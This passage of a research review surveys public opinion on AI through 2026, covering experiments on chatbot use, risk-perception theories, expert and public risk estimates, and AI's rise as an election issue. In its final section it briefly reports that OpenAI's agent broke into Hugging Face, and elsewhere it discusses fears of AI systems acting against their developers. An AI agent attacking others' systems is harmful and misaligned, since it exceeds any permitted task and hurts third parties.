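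These trends are hard to square with the idea that people will stop worrying about AI once they have all tried it. But AI companies were also in the news constantly, and people might have become even angrier if they hadn't been using the products. A couple of years of bad headlines could hide an effect of only 5 points.

### Experiments that assign use

The cleanest way to test whether using AI changes people's views is to decide at random who uses it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They asked everyone to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the other 537 not to. Then they asked both groups about AI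 and politics.

People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Because people were assigned to groups at random, how much they already liked AI can't explain these differences. This is good evidence that using a chatbot can reduce people's concern, at least briefly.

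The ChatGPT group showed more support for state-funded retraining and placed themselves slightly further to the left, so the experiment didn't make people more hostile to government in general. It also didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought other people might lose out. That fits the Annenberg figures, in which many people who expect AI to do good still want the government to do more about it.

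It is unclear how long the effect lasts. The typical participant finished the survey in 28 minutes and answered the questions about AI right after the tasks. Those who had just had help with tedious work may simply have felt better about the tool that had helped them. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23 percent said they never used them. In mid-2023, few people had seen AI take over much of their own work. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* notes that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI gets more powerful and companies use it more widely.

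The 8-point gap in support for regulation between heavy users and non-users in the Annenberg survey of Americans is about the same size as the gap between the two British groups in the experiment after less than half an hour. Many of the heavy users have spent hundreds of hours with AI, so the American gap should be far larger if every hour with a chatbot made people a little less keen on regulation. The comparison is loose because the questions, countries and years were different, but it suggests that any effect of use on support for regulation either comes early and then stops growing, or fades.

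*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment, in which a first conversation had a narrow effect. In April 2023, some of the 220 participants had a short chat with a bot based on GPT-3.5. Those who did were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more and became more realistic about what it could do. They were also somewhat less afraid of AI in familiar settings such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect, but it found no clear difference in fear of the speculative dangers that most concern many AI safety researchers.

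The British participants became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, unlike those in the other experiment. Haslberger and colleagues had almost five times as many participants and gave them useful work to do instead of a chat, so their result deserves more weight. Neither experiment can show how using AI for months affects people's views.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a longer trial, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. About 43 percent of the conversations in the personal group involved emotional support, compared with almost none in the impersonal group. The researchers found that this kind of use shifted people's preferences about AI support even when they hadn't chosen it. But every group used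 ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't compare users with non-users. People's preferences about emotional support also reveal little about whether they want stricter rules for AI companies.

### Comparisons between countries

Most of the evidence on use and worry comes from the United States and Britain, and the same pattern may not hold elsewhere. The broadest recent comparison, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), uses answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples of the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The samples include Bangladesh, Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Peru, Sweden and the United States, and interviews began in 2024 or 2025. When asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57 percent of those who chose one or the other said it was good. About 12 percent of the full sample had never heard of AI.

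A general belief that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of a favourable answer, and it was among the leading predictors in all 24 samples. This belief is another plausible reason for the gap between users and non-users, since someone who expects good things from science is likely both to try a chatbot and to think well of AI. The Annenberg center didn't account for this belief.

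Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49 to 62 percent across the groups, so most of the disagreement was between people with broadly similar values. People who were less guided by religion and family duty were more favourable to AI in one largely secular group, but they seemed less favourable in a group of civic-minded people who trusted institutions, where the result was weaker.

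National averages can be misleading about individuals. Within each country in the study, people who were optimistic about science were more likely to approve of AI. This link is hard to see in the national averages because the more religious and traditional countries had the highest average approval of AI without being especially optimistic about science.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI use. For example, 80 percent of people might use AI in one country and 30 percent in another. In the first, 70 percent of both users and non-users might think AI is good for humanity, compared with 50 percent of both groups in the second. A chart of the two countries would show higher approval where more people use AI, even though users and non-users within each country are equally likely to approve. The countries might differ because of their economies, their newspapers or how much people trust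 their governments.

The Center for Social Informatics (2026) at the University of Ljubljana surveyed 1,435 people from a Slovenian probability panel in May. Use of generative AI among adult internet users had risen from 51 to 80 percent in a year, and concern about AI's development, its effect on work, and privacy had also grown. We can't infer from this that using AI made Slovenians more worried, because the concern might have grown among people who had used it for years, people who still refused to, or newcomers who took it up reluctantly because their colleagues had.

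International surveys also measure different things. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) used data from 30,994 people in 35 countries to study how willing people are to hand socially important roles to AI, which is a separate question from whether they use it or think it is good for humanity. A country could have many chatbot users and still strongly oppose giving AI authority over anyone. In the Rutgers survey, more than a quarter of Americans used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make an unsupervised final decision about a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

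## Why might users miss the largest risks?

Most Americans acknowledge even the largest risks of AI when a pollster names them. In September 2026, 73 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. But because the question was about what AI "could potentially" do, someone who put the danger at one in a hundred might still answer "somewhat concerned". In another September poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Far fewer people think AI is likely to make humanity extinct, at 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled around the start of June, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

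Users who miss the largest risks have usually heard of them. The question is why a danger that people acknowledge might still seem improbable, remote, or unrelated to the chatbot on their phone.

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The question didn't measure how large either worry was, so it doesn't support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, that Americans are much more worried about misuse. Many safety researchers fear systems that act against their developers' wishes, which is a different danger from a terrorist using a chatbot. Misuse is the danger that publishing a model's weights increases most directly.

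### What comes to mind without prompting

A pollster who reads out a danger can't learn whether people would have thought of it themselves. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) comes closer to showing what people think of unprompted. In March and April, the polling firm asked 1,087 US adults open questions, recorded their spoken answers and sorted the transcripts. When asked how they felt about artificial intelligence, the largest group, 33 percent, was concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio). Extinction was not among them, although a few people remarked that even the builders of AI don't seem to be in control.

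One 52-year-old man from Ohio noticed a risk but put off worrying about it. He told Slingshot that AI could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, "but for now, I'm enjoying having information made available instantly."

Most of the other questions supplied alarming facts, so they measure how people react to a risk, not whether it was already on their minds. After hearing an AI executive's warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, 48 percent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. When Slingshot described how xAI's chatbot Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and thousands more of children, 13 percent volunteered that they hadn't heard about it. The true share may be higher, since nobody was required to say so.

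### Harms too rare to notice

Users learn much of what they know about a chatbot from their own conversations with it, which are a poor guide to serious but rare harms. Suppose, for illustration, that one use in a million causes serious harm, such as a user taking a dangerous dose of medicine on the chatbot's advice. Somebody who uses the chatbot ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, would have about a 0.4 percent chance of being seriously harmed that year. Out of 1,000 such users, about 996 would get through the year unharmed and could honestly recommend the chatbot to a friend. Yet a billion people using it just as often would suffer about 10,000 serious harms a day.

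| Invented rate of serious harm | Chance that one user meets it in a year | Harms a day among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 97% | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.6% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0004% | 10 |

Someone who uses AI ten times a day for a year without harm can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3 in 3,650 uses, or one in 1,200. At that rate, a billion such users would suffer about eight million harms a day.

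People also tend to read too much into small samples of this kind. In one problem from *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004), participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent gambled. Of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes, 72 percent gambled, partly because many saw the large loss too rarely, or never, before they stopped sampling. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with chatbots.

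Friends and newspapers can tell users about some harms they haven't experienced themselves. If our user knows 150 people who use the chatbot as much as she does, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one of them experiences a one-in-a-million harm in a given year. She may hear about it, but only if the victim realises the chatbot caused it and talks about it. For a one-in-a-billion harm, the chance that someone she knows experiences it falls to about 0.05 percent. If a catastrophe hasn't happened yet, none of her acquaintances can have experienced it.

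The people harmed by AI may not be users. A hospital patient whose operation is cancelled because of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used a chatbot, while the attacker was a user who found the product helpful.

This explanation fits a user who finds no danger in her own chatbot, but it doesn't explain why 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human extinction, which nobody has experienced. Their fears must come partly from something other than experience. One woman who opposed AI in war told Slingshot that in Hollywood films "it never ends well."

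### Pleasant and familiar tools

Users may also judge AI's risks by how much they like it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic with an influential 1994 study of how people who see large benefits in a technology tend to see small risks in it, and vice versa. In reality, risk and benefit more often go together, because people rarely tolerate something dangerous unless it is useful. Slovic and other psychologists came to explain the mismatch by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about a thing. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information only about a technology's benefits, and those people tended to change their view of its risks as well.

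Opinions about AI show a sign of the same shortcut. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs". The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Some of this correlation may come from the survey's design, because each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, and anyone who drew several grim ones would report high risk and low benefit. But experts rated random sets of the same size, so the design wouldn't explain why the correlation was so much stronger among the public.

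In the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT made people less likely to call AI a threat to humanity. This is better evidence that liking AI makes people overlook its dangers than a correlation, which can't show cause. However, a general liking for AI should make people worry less about all its risks, yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, frequent users were as likely as non-users to expect harm to privacy.

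Familiarity is a related explanation. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that people's ratings of dozens of hazards mostly reflect two qualities. One is dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many at once. The other is how unknown a hazard is, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Nuclear accidents score high on both, while bicycles score high on neither. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

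By these measures, a chatbot looks like a bicycle. The user chooses to open it, can close it at any time, and has probably used it for months without incident. "Future AI systems" look more like a nuclear reactor. This would explain how the same person can feel at ease with ChatGPT and still tell Quinnipiac pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. She doesn't think of ChatGPT as an early version of those future systems.

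People can overlook serious harm when it is familiar. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* compares West Nile virus, which people in some areas fear because it is new and uncertain, with fine particles in polluted air, which they fear too little because the danger is chronic and few know about it. The equivalent for AI would be slow damage, such as people gradually losing the ability to do their work without help. Dread theory explains Quinnipiac's comparison less well, because more people chose criminals with software than autonomous agents, which are newer and seem harder to control. People may find criminals easier to imagine because they have seen them before.

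### Risk to oneself and risk to society

In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI advances were likely to reduce job opportunities. But only 30 percent of employed people were concerned about AI making their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier, as TechSpot reported. Dreksler and colleagues had found the same pattern in surveys from North America and Europe, where people mostly expected AI to increase unemployment but not to replace them personally.

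In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that news reports change people's judgment of how common or important a problem is in society but have much less effect on how much danger they think they face themselves. Three studies supported it. For AI, this implies that news about rogue agents could greatly increase people's concern for humanity without making them nervous about using a chatbot.

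The gap between the two job figures doesn't necessarily reflect wishful thinking. If everyone expected AI to eliminate one job in ten, all of them would predict fewer opportunities, and nine in ten would be right to think their own job was safe. By that standard, 30 percent may even be too many. Bias would be clearer if most workers in one occupation expected it to shrink by half and most also expected to keep their own jobs in it.

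Brauner and colleagues' German survey is evidence against a deep split between how people judge risks to themselves and risks to society. Participants rated each statement for both, and the two ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers dropped the societal ratings from their analysis. Participants could still have rated the risk to themselves lower every time, since a correlation doesn't measure the size of a gap. Answering the two questions side by side may also have encouraged them to be consistent.

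The split between perceived risk to others and perceived risk to oneself should matter least for the largest risks. A worker can imagine AI taking other people's jobs while she keeps hers, but she can't coherently imagine surviving human extinction. If people do rate extinction as a serious danger to humanity but a slight one to themselves, they are probably answering the question about humanity with a general opinion rather than a forecast.

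### Psychological distance

A risk can also seem remote to people because it is far in the future, happens elsewhere, affects strangers or is unlikely. Psychologists call this psychological distance. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the main theory of it, argued that people think about distant things in abstract terms and nearby things in concrete ones. Someone might therefore agree that AI could be catastrophic but think of the catastrophe only in abstract terms, as she might think of the sun eventually burning out.

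*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a personalised story can make distant risks feel closer. Participants described their circumstances to an AI system, which wrote the start of a story about a crisis in their own life. They then continued the story themselves, for about six minutes in the first study, and could accept or ignore short suggestions from the system. The first study had 1,007 participants and used a story about a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. The second had 894 participants and used a story about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read a professionally written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

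The personal stories made the risks feel closer in both studies, where the average participant in the personal-story group felt closer to the issue than about 64 percent of those who had read the professional story. The effects on policy opinions were less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, a large effect for a six-minute task, while support for science funding rose by 0.10, which could have been due to chance. The second study also used a more detailed measure of opinion, which may explain some of the difference.

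People who knew little about science funding beforehand became somewhat more supportive, while those who knew more hardly changed their views. AI might resemble either topic. Most people know little about how frontier models work, as with satellites, but they have heard a lot about AI in general, and many already have opinions about it. Nobody seems to have run this test on AI risk.

Slingshot's survey suggests that concrete detail doesn't always make AI more frightening. People mostly opposed using AI in war when the question was general, but a plurality approved when told that the US military had used it to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. That question also described a benefit, the speed of the work, so it did more than make the use of AI concrete. Vivid descriptions of AI may increase or reduce support for restrictions, depending on what people picture.

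### Models that people can't try

Even careful users can judge only the models they have access to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. On April 20, 2026, the record for tasks that a model completed 80 percent of the time was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's withheld Mythos model, about twice the previous record. Ordinary users could not have discovered this increase by chatting with the models available to them.

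The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares predictions by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting events. Asked when AI would manage 8-hour tasks with 80 percent success, the median expert predicted 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups gave similar predictions for the end of 2026, between 3 and 3.5 hours, but the public expected much slower progress after that. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so even the superforecasters' prediction of 2028 looks too late.

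An ordinary user might not notice a powerful model's risks even after it goes on sale. Someone who asks Claude Fable 5 for a recipe won't discover that a model of its class can find flaws in an operating system. If she asks about hacking, safeguards divert her request, so she learns that the company considers the subject dangerous but can't see why.

Users have to extrapolate from products that companies have selected and restricted for them. This seems the most plausible reason for users in particular to underestimate the largest risks, but it is almost untested. The best hint comes from the institute's next survey, in which some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. Those forecasters were following the news closely, so ordinary users might not react the same way. Researchers could test the explanation by showing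 ordinary users a recorded demonstration of what a withheld model can do, then asking what they expect and fear.

### Are experts more worried than the public?

Several studies find that the public worries more about AI risks than experts do, although experts are usually the ones assumed to see risks that users miss. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Voters rated AI risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and they gave existential risks in particular a higher probability. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging.

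Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) suggests the opposite. In May and June, respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

| Study | What it measured | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Likelihood and impact of 18 risks | Higher on both | Lower on both |
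| Brauner and colleagues | Average risk, from −100 to +100 | 35 | 19 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Median probability of a major harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% |

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI as a whole but thinks a major harm event by 2050 is less likely. Both results can be true if people mostly express unease when they rate AI on a scale, but consider what would have to happen when they estimate the probability of a defined event. Members of the public also expect slower progress, which would leave less time for AI to cause such harm before then. Experts probably also realise how low the threshold is, since a single power grid failure could meet it. Superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI's overall effect, with 70 percent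 expecting it to be positive, but they also gave the highest probability of a major harm event, at 70 percent. These views are compatible because someone can expect AI to kill some people and still think its benefits will outweigh the harm.

The public's risk estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project that began in 2022, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5 percent with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

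Experts' estimates vary widely too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025, then revised their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent or more. That figure is far too high because the risks overlap a great deal, but it shows how alarming the ratings are when taken literally.

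The forecasting institute's experts were much less worried. Multiplying their median answers gives roughly a 15 percent chance of a major harm event by 2031, even though 50 deaths would have been enough for an event to count. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5 percent. The comparison is rough because both definitions include losses of $100 billion, but at least one group's estimate is probably far too high or too low.

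Survey results also depend on who volunteers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers to get their 120 respondents, and worried researchers may have been more or less willing to reply than others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard talk on existential risk, the median audience member put the danger from unimpeded AI development at 50 percent. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. The gap between any one panel and the public therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of what users fail to see. A comparison is most useful when it concerns something experts can observe and users can't, such as the abilities of a withheld model.

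### Seeing the risk and carrying on

Perhaps users see the risks well enough but have no useful way to act on them. In the poll that Jain describes, 27 percent of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI. With figures this rounded, the two rates are practically the same, so expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on how people ranked the issue.

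This counts against the view that people only lack awareness. It could reflect helplessness, which some of Slingshot's respondents expressed when they said that AI's effect on jobs had gone too far to stop. A simpler explanation is that many people who call extinction "likely" may not quite mean it. Someone who truly expected extinction would surely rank it above the price of petrol, unless they thought no politician could do anything about it.

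Others blame denial. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the arguments of speakers on AI risk, six of whom blamed complacency or denial for delaying safety. They were talking about researchers and institutions that find the risks too unsettling to face, not people who use a chatbot for homework. Two speakers argued that fiction and culture had conditioned the public to fear AI more than the facts justify. Applied to the public, denial would lead people to underestimate the risks, while conditioning would lead people to overestimate them. The surveys of experts don't settle which error is more common.

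Daily experience may also be good evidence that some fears are exaggerated. A person might think it equally likely that a chatbot causes serious harm once in a thousand uses or once in a million. After 3,650 uses without harm, she should favour the lower rate by about 38 to 1, because at the higher rate the chatbot would almost certainly have harmed her by then. Frequent users who have stopped worrying about constant, obvious harm are right to do so, and experts who predicted such harm should listen to them.

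She can learn almost nothing from the same year of use about whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion, because a harmless year is more than 99 percent likely at either rate. Nor can she learn from it whether a more capable system would obey its developers. So experience can justify worrying less about the chatbot, but it doesn't change the largest risks. A user makes a mistake only if she treats that experience as a reason to worry less about those risks too.

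### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true of the same person, but they predict that different things would change that person's mind. Researchers could test them by randomly dividing several thousand users into groups, giving each group something different, and asking everyone about the same risks before and afterwards.

| What the group gets | Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
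|---|---|---|
| An estimate of serious harms among all users | Rare harms | Concern rises, mostly among people who follow little news |
| A pleasant or irritating session with the same chatbot | Good feelings | Ratings of all risks move together, even those that have nothing to do with the session |
| Evidence that today's chatbots are early versions of the systems experts fear | Familiarity | Worry about future AI spreads to the chatbot |
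| A news report about harm from AI | Split between self and society | Concern for the country rises and concern for oneself hardly changes |
| A personal story about a future AI failure | Psychological distance | Concern rises most among people who thought AI had little to do with them |
| A demonstration of a withheld model | Limited view from consumer products | People expect faster progress and become more worried |
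| A realistic way to influence AI policy | Lack of means to act | Action increases and concern stays the same |

If nothing in the table had much effect, the most likely explanation would be that users had already weighed the risks and thought them small or tolerable. The researchers would need to check again some weeks later, because the fear caused by a vivid demonstration can fade quickly.

They would also need to test whether people notice a danger without being told about it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) offers a suitable design. Participants rated their concern about twelve named AI risks. They also read descriptions of ten realistic uses of AI, which didn't mention what might go wrong, and rated how risky each seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it. A frequent user who was very concerned about the named risks but rated the realistic uses as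 low-risk would know the dangers by name but fail to recognise them in a product she might use.

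## When does AI become a priority for the public?

AI moved up Americans' list of priorities during 2026, mostly in the last few months before the November elections. But it started from almost nothing, and by October it still ranked far below the cost of living. Concern about AI had already jumped three years earlier and then levelled off.

### Concern and priority since 2023

Only a series that repeats the same question can show a trend, because a change of wording can shift results more than years of real change in opinion. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from a polling firm that works with Democrats, reports that in early 2026, 18 percent of respondents were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 44 percent were optimistic about its "future development". The published answers to the first question add up to only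 86 percent, so it presumably had a neutral option that some people chose instead of "optimistic". Had the two questions been asked a year apart, the difference could have been mistaken for a large change in opinion.

Pew Research Center has one of the longest series of surveys on attitudes to AI. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and then hardly changed, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025. Fewer than one in five adults had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, so most of the people who became worried that year can't have become worried by using it.

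Support for AI regulation was already high and has probably grown slightly, since three polling series all rose. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, while only 12 percent wanted less. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* shows a smaller rise among likely voters, from 61 percent in March to 64 percent in September. That rise could easily be chance, since the margin of error for a difference between two polls of this size is about 4 points. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, the share who said government had done too little rose from 65 to 68 percent between the spring and summer, which could also be chance.

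The share of Americans who consider AI a priority rose much faster. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 percent picked AI. That rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested that year. By October, about as many people picked AI as picked crime or taxes, but 61 percent picked inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent jobs and the economy, and 41 percent health care. Since two-thirds of Americans wanted more AI regulation, at least 45 percent wanted it but left AI out of their top five.

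Blue Rose describes a similar pattern from earlier in the year. AI had grown in importance more than any other issue over the previous twelve months, but it ranked 29th out of 39 issues.

To measure salience, a pollster has to ask an open-ended question. Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Its nearest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup (2026) reports this category at 1 percent in April and less than half a percent in every other month from January to July. In July, that meant fewer than six of the 1,200 people interviewed. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* continues the series to September, and the category never rises above 1 percent.

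Gallup's categories hide some concern about AI. Interviewers would probably have counted fear of losing a job to AI under unemployment, and anger about a data center's effect on power bills under the cost of living. But only 1 percent of respondents mentioned unemployment in July, so there can't have been many who named job loss from AI.

The share of people who choose AI from a list of issues depends on how many they may pick. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October in which 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue.

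| What people could choose | When | Share choosing AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| The most important problem, in their own words (Gallup) | January–September 2026 | 1% or less |
| The single most important issue (NBC, reported by Reason) | October 2026 | 3% |
| Their two most important issues (the poll in which 27 percent expected extinction) | Around June 2026 | 6% |
| Five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | October 2026 | 21% |

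The questions differ in other ways, but much of the climb from 1 to 21 percent must come from the extra choices. If people picked five issues at random from a list of twenty, each issue would get 25 percent. Navigator's series is therefore good evidence that AI has risen as a priority, but weak evidence that it ranks high. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The group that commissioned the poll had good reason to hope for AI to rank higher, because its founder is Alex Bores, a New York politician who became a leading target of the AI industry when he ran for Congress.

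### Local effects and distant warnings

One explanation for the rise is that AI starts to matter to people when they can see it affecting their own town, job or bills, and that warnings about the distant future don't make it matter more. The best evidence for this is from the Annenberg panel. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centers "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent, an increase of 12 points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 17). The average rise was almost the same among people who answered both times. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 40 percent, a change well within the margin of error.

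Nearly all of the increase in opposition to data centers was in strong opposition, which grew from 31 to 44 percent. Republicans moved 15 points toward opposition and Democrats moved 12. Frequent users of AI moved about as much as people who never use it.

The Annenberg result seems to reflect what people can easily picture more than what they have experienced. Most of these respondents cannot have watched a data center go up nearby in four months. Many had probably read or heard about fights in other people's towns and imagined one in their own. Mary Fisher, a retired woman in Jacksonville, Florida, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders of the Associated Press that data centers hadn't "come across my desk" as something to worry about.

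Opposition also grows when data centers are closer to home and nothing else changes. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

A second series, from a question that did not mention anybody's neighbourhood, complicates the local explanation. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 percent in 2025 to 53 percent in July 2026. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, with the share who were this concerned rising from about half to about two-thirds. Perhaps people worry about the physical side of AI, such as its power lines and cooling water, even when they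 live far from it, because they already know what a strained grid or a dry reservoir would mean.

The only comparable trend on jobs comes from Quinnipiac, which found that the share of employed people worried about their own job rose from 21 to 30 percent in the year to March 2026. In a single Blue Rose snapshot from that month, 79 percent were concerned that the government has no plan for workers displaced by AI, and 56 percent were concerned that AI would cost them or a relative a job within a year. Only 52 percent were concerned about such a job loss from any cause, which is inconsistent if the answers are read as forecasts, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Mentioning AI seems to have made job loss more worrying. A figure like the 56 percent could therefore rise because news about AI became more frightening, even if nobody thought their job was less secure.

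There is even less evidence on electricity bills and children. The Annenberg center asked about household utility costs only in the spring, when 38 percent expected AI to make them worse and 26 percent weren't sure. It asked about children's safety online only in the summer, when 61 percent expected harm. We can't tell from either question whether opinion changed, and there seems to be no repeated question from 2026 about children and chatbots. Such a question would be a good test of the local explanation, because parents can see their children talking to chatbots at home.

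The comparison within the Annenberg panel is also uneven. For the national question, respondents judged AI's overall effect over ten years, good and bad together, so someone who became more afraid of rogue systems and more hopeful about new medicines might have given the same answer twice. The data center question was about one thing with obvious drawbacks and few benefits to the person answering. It would be fairer to ask the same people, several months apart, how worried they were about each of several harms, some nearby and some remote.

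### The break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings

Distant warnings about AI seem to have done little to change public opinion in 2026. In July, news broke that OpenAI's agent had attacked Hugging Face, and in September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. When Quinnipiac University polled Americans in September, 53 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent said it would do more good than harm, little changed from March.

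This is weak evidence that the events had no effect. A hacked website in July did not change most people's daily lives, and someone could find the attack alarming and still expect the same help with emails as before. Answers to a question about loss of control would have been more likely to show a change. Quinnipiac asked a question of this kind and found 73 percent concerned about human survival, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it is unclear whether concern had risen since the spring.

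AI did become a higher priority around the time of the September warnings. In Navigator's polling, the share of people who put AI in their top five rose by 4 points from December to August, then by 10 points in the next two months, reaching 21 percent in October. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 12 percent. The warnings seem a natural explanation for the other 9 points.

Other events in those two months could also have changed opinion. The election campaign reached its height, candidates in several states ran advertisements about data centers, and companies released new models. To measure the warnings' effect, a researcher would need to know how Americans would have answered in October without the warnings. A poll taken in August can't provide that, because it records opinion before the other events as well as before the warnings.

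The same problem affects unchanged poll results. If the break-in had made 5 percent of Americans expect more harm from AI, and helpful new products had made another 5 percent expect less, Quinnipiac would have found no change even though both had affected public opinion.

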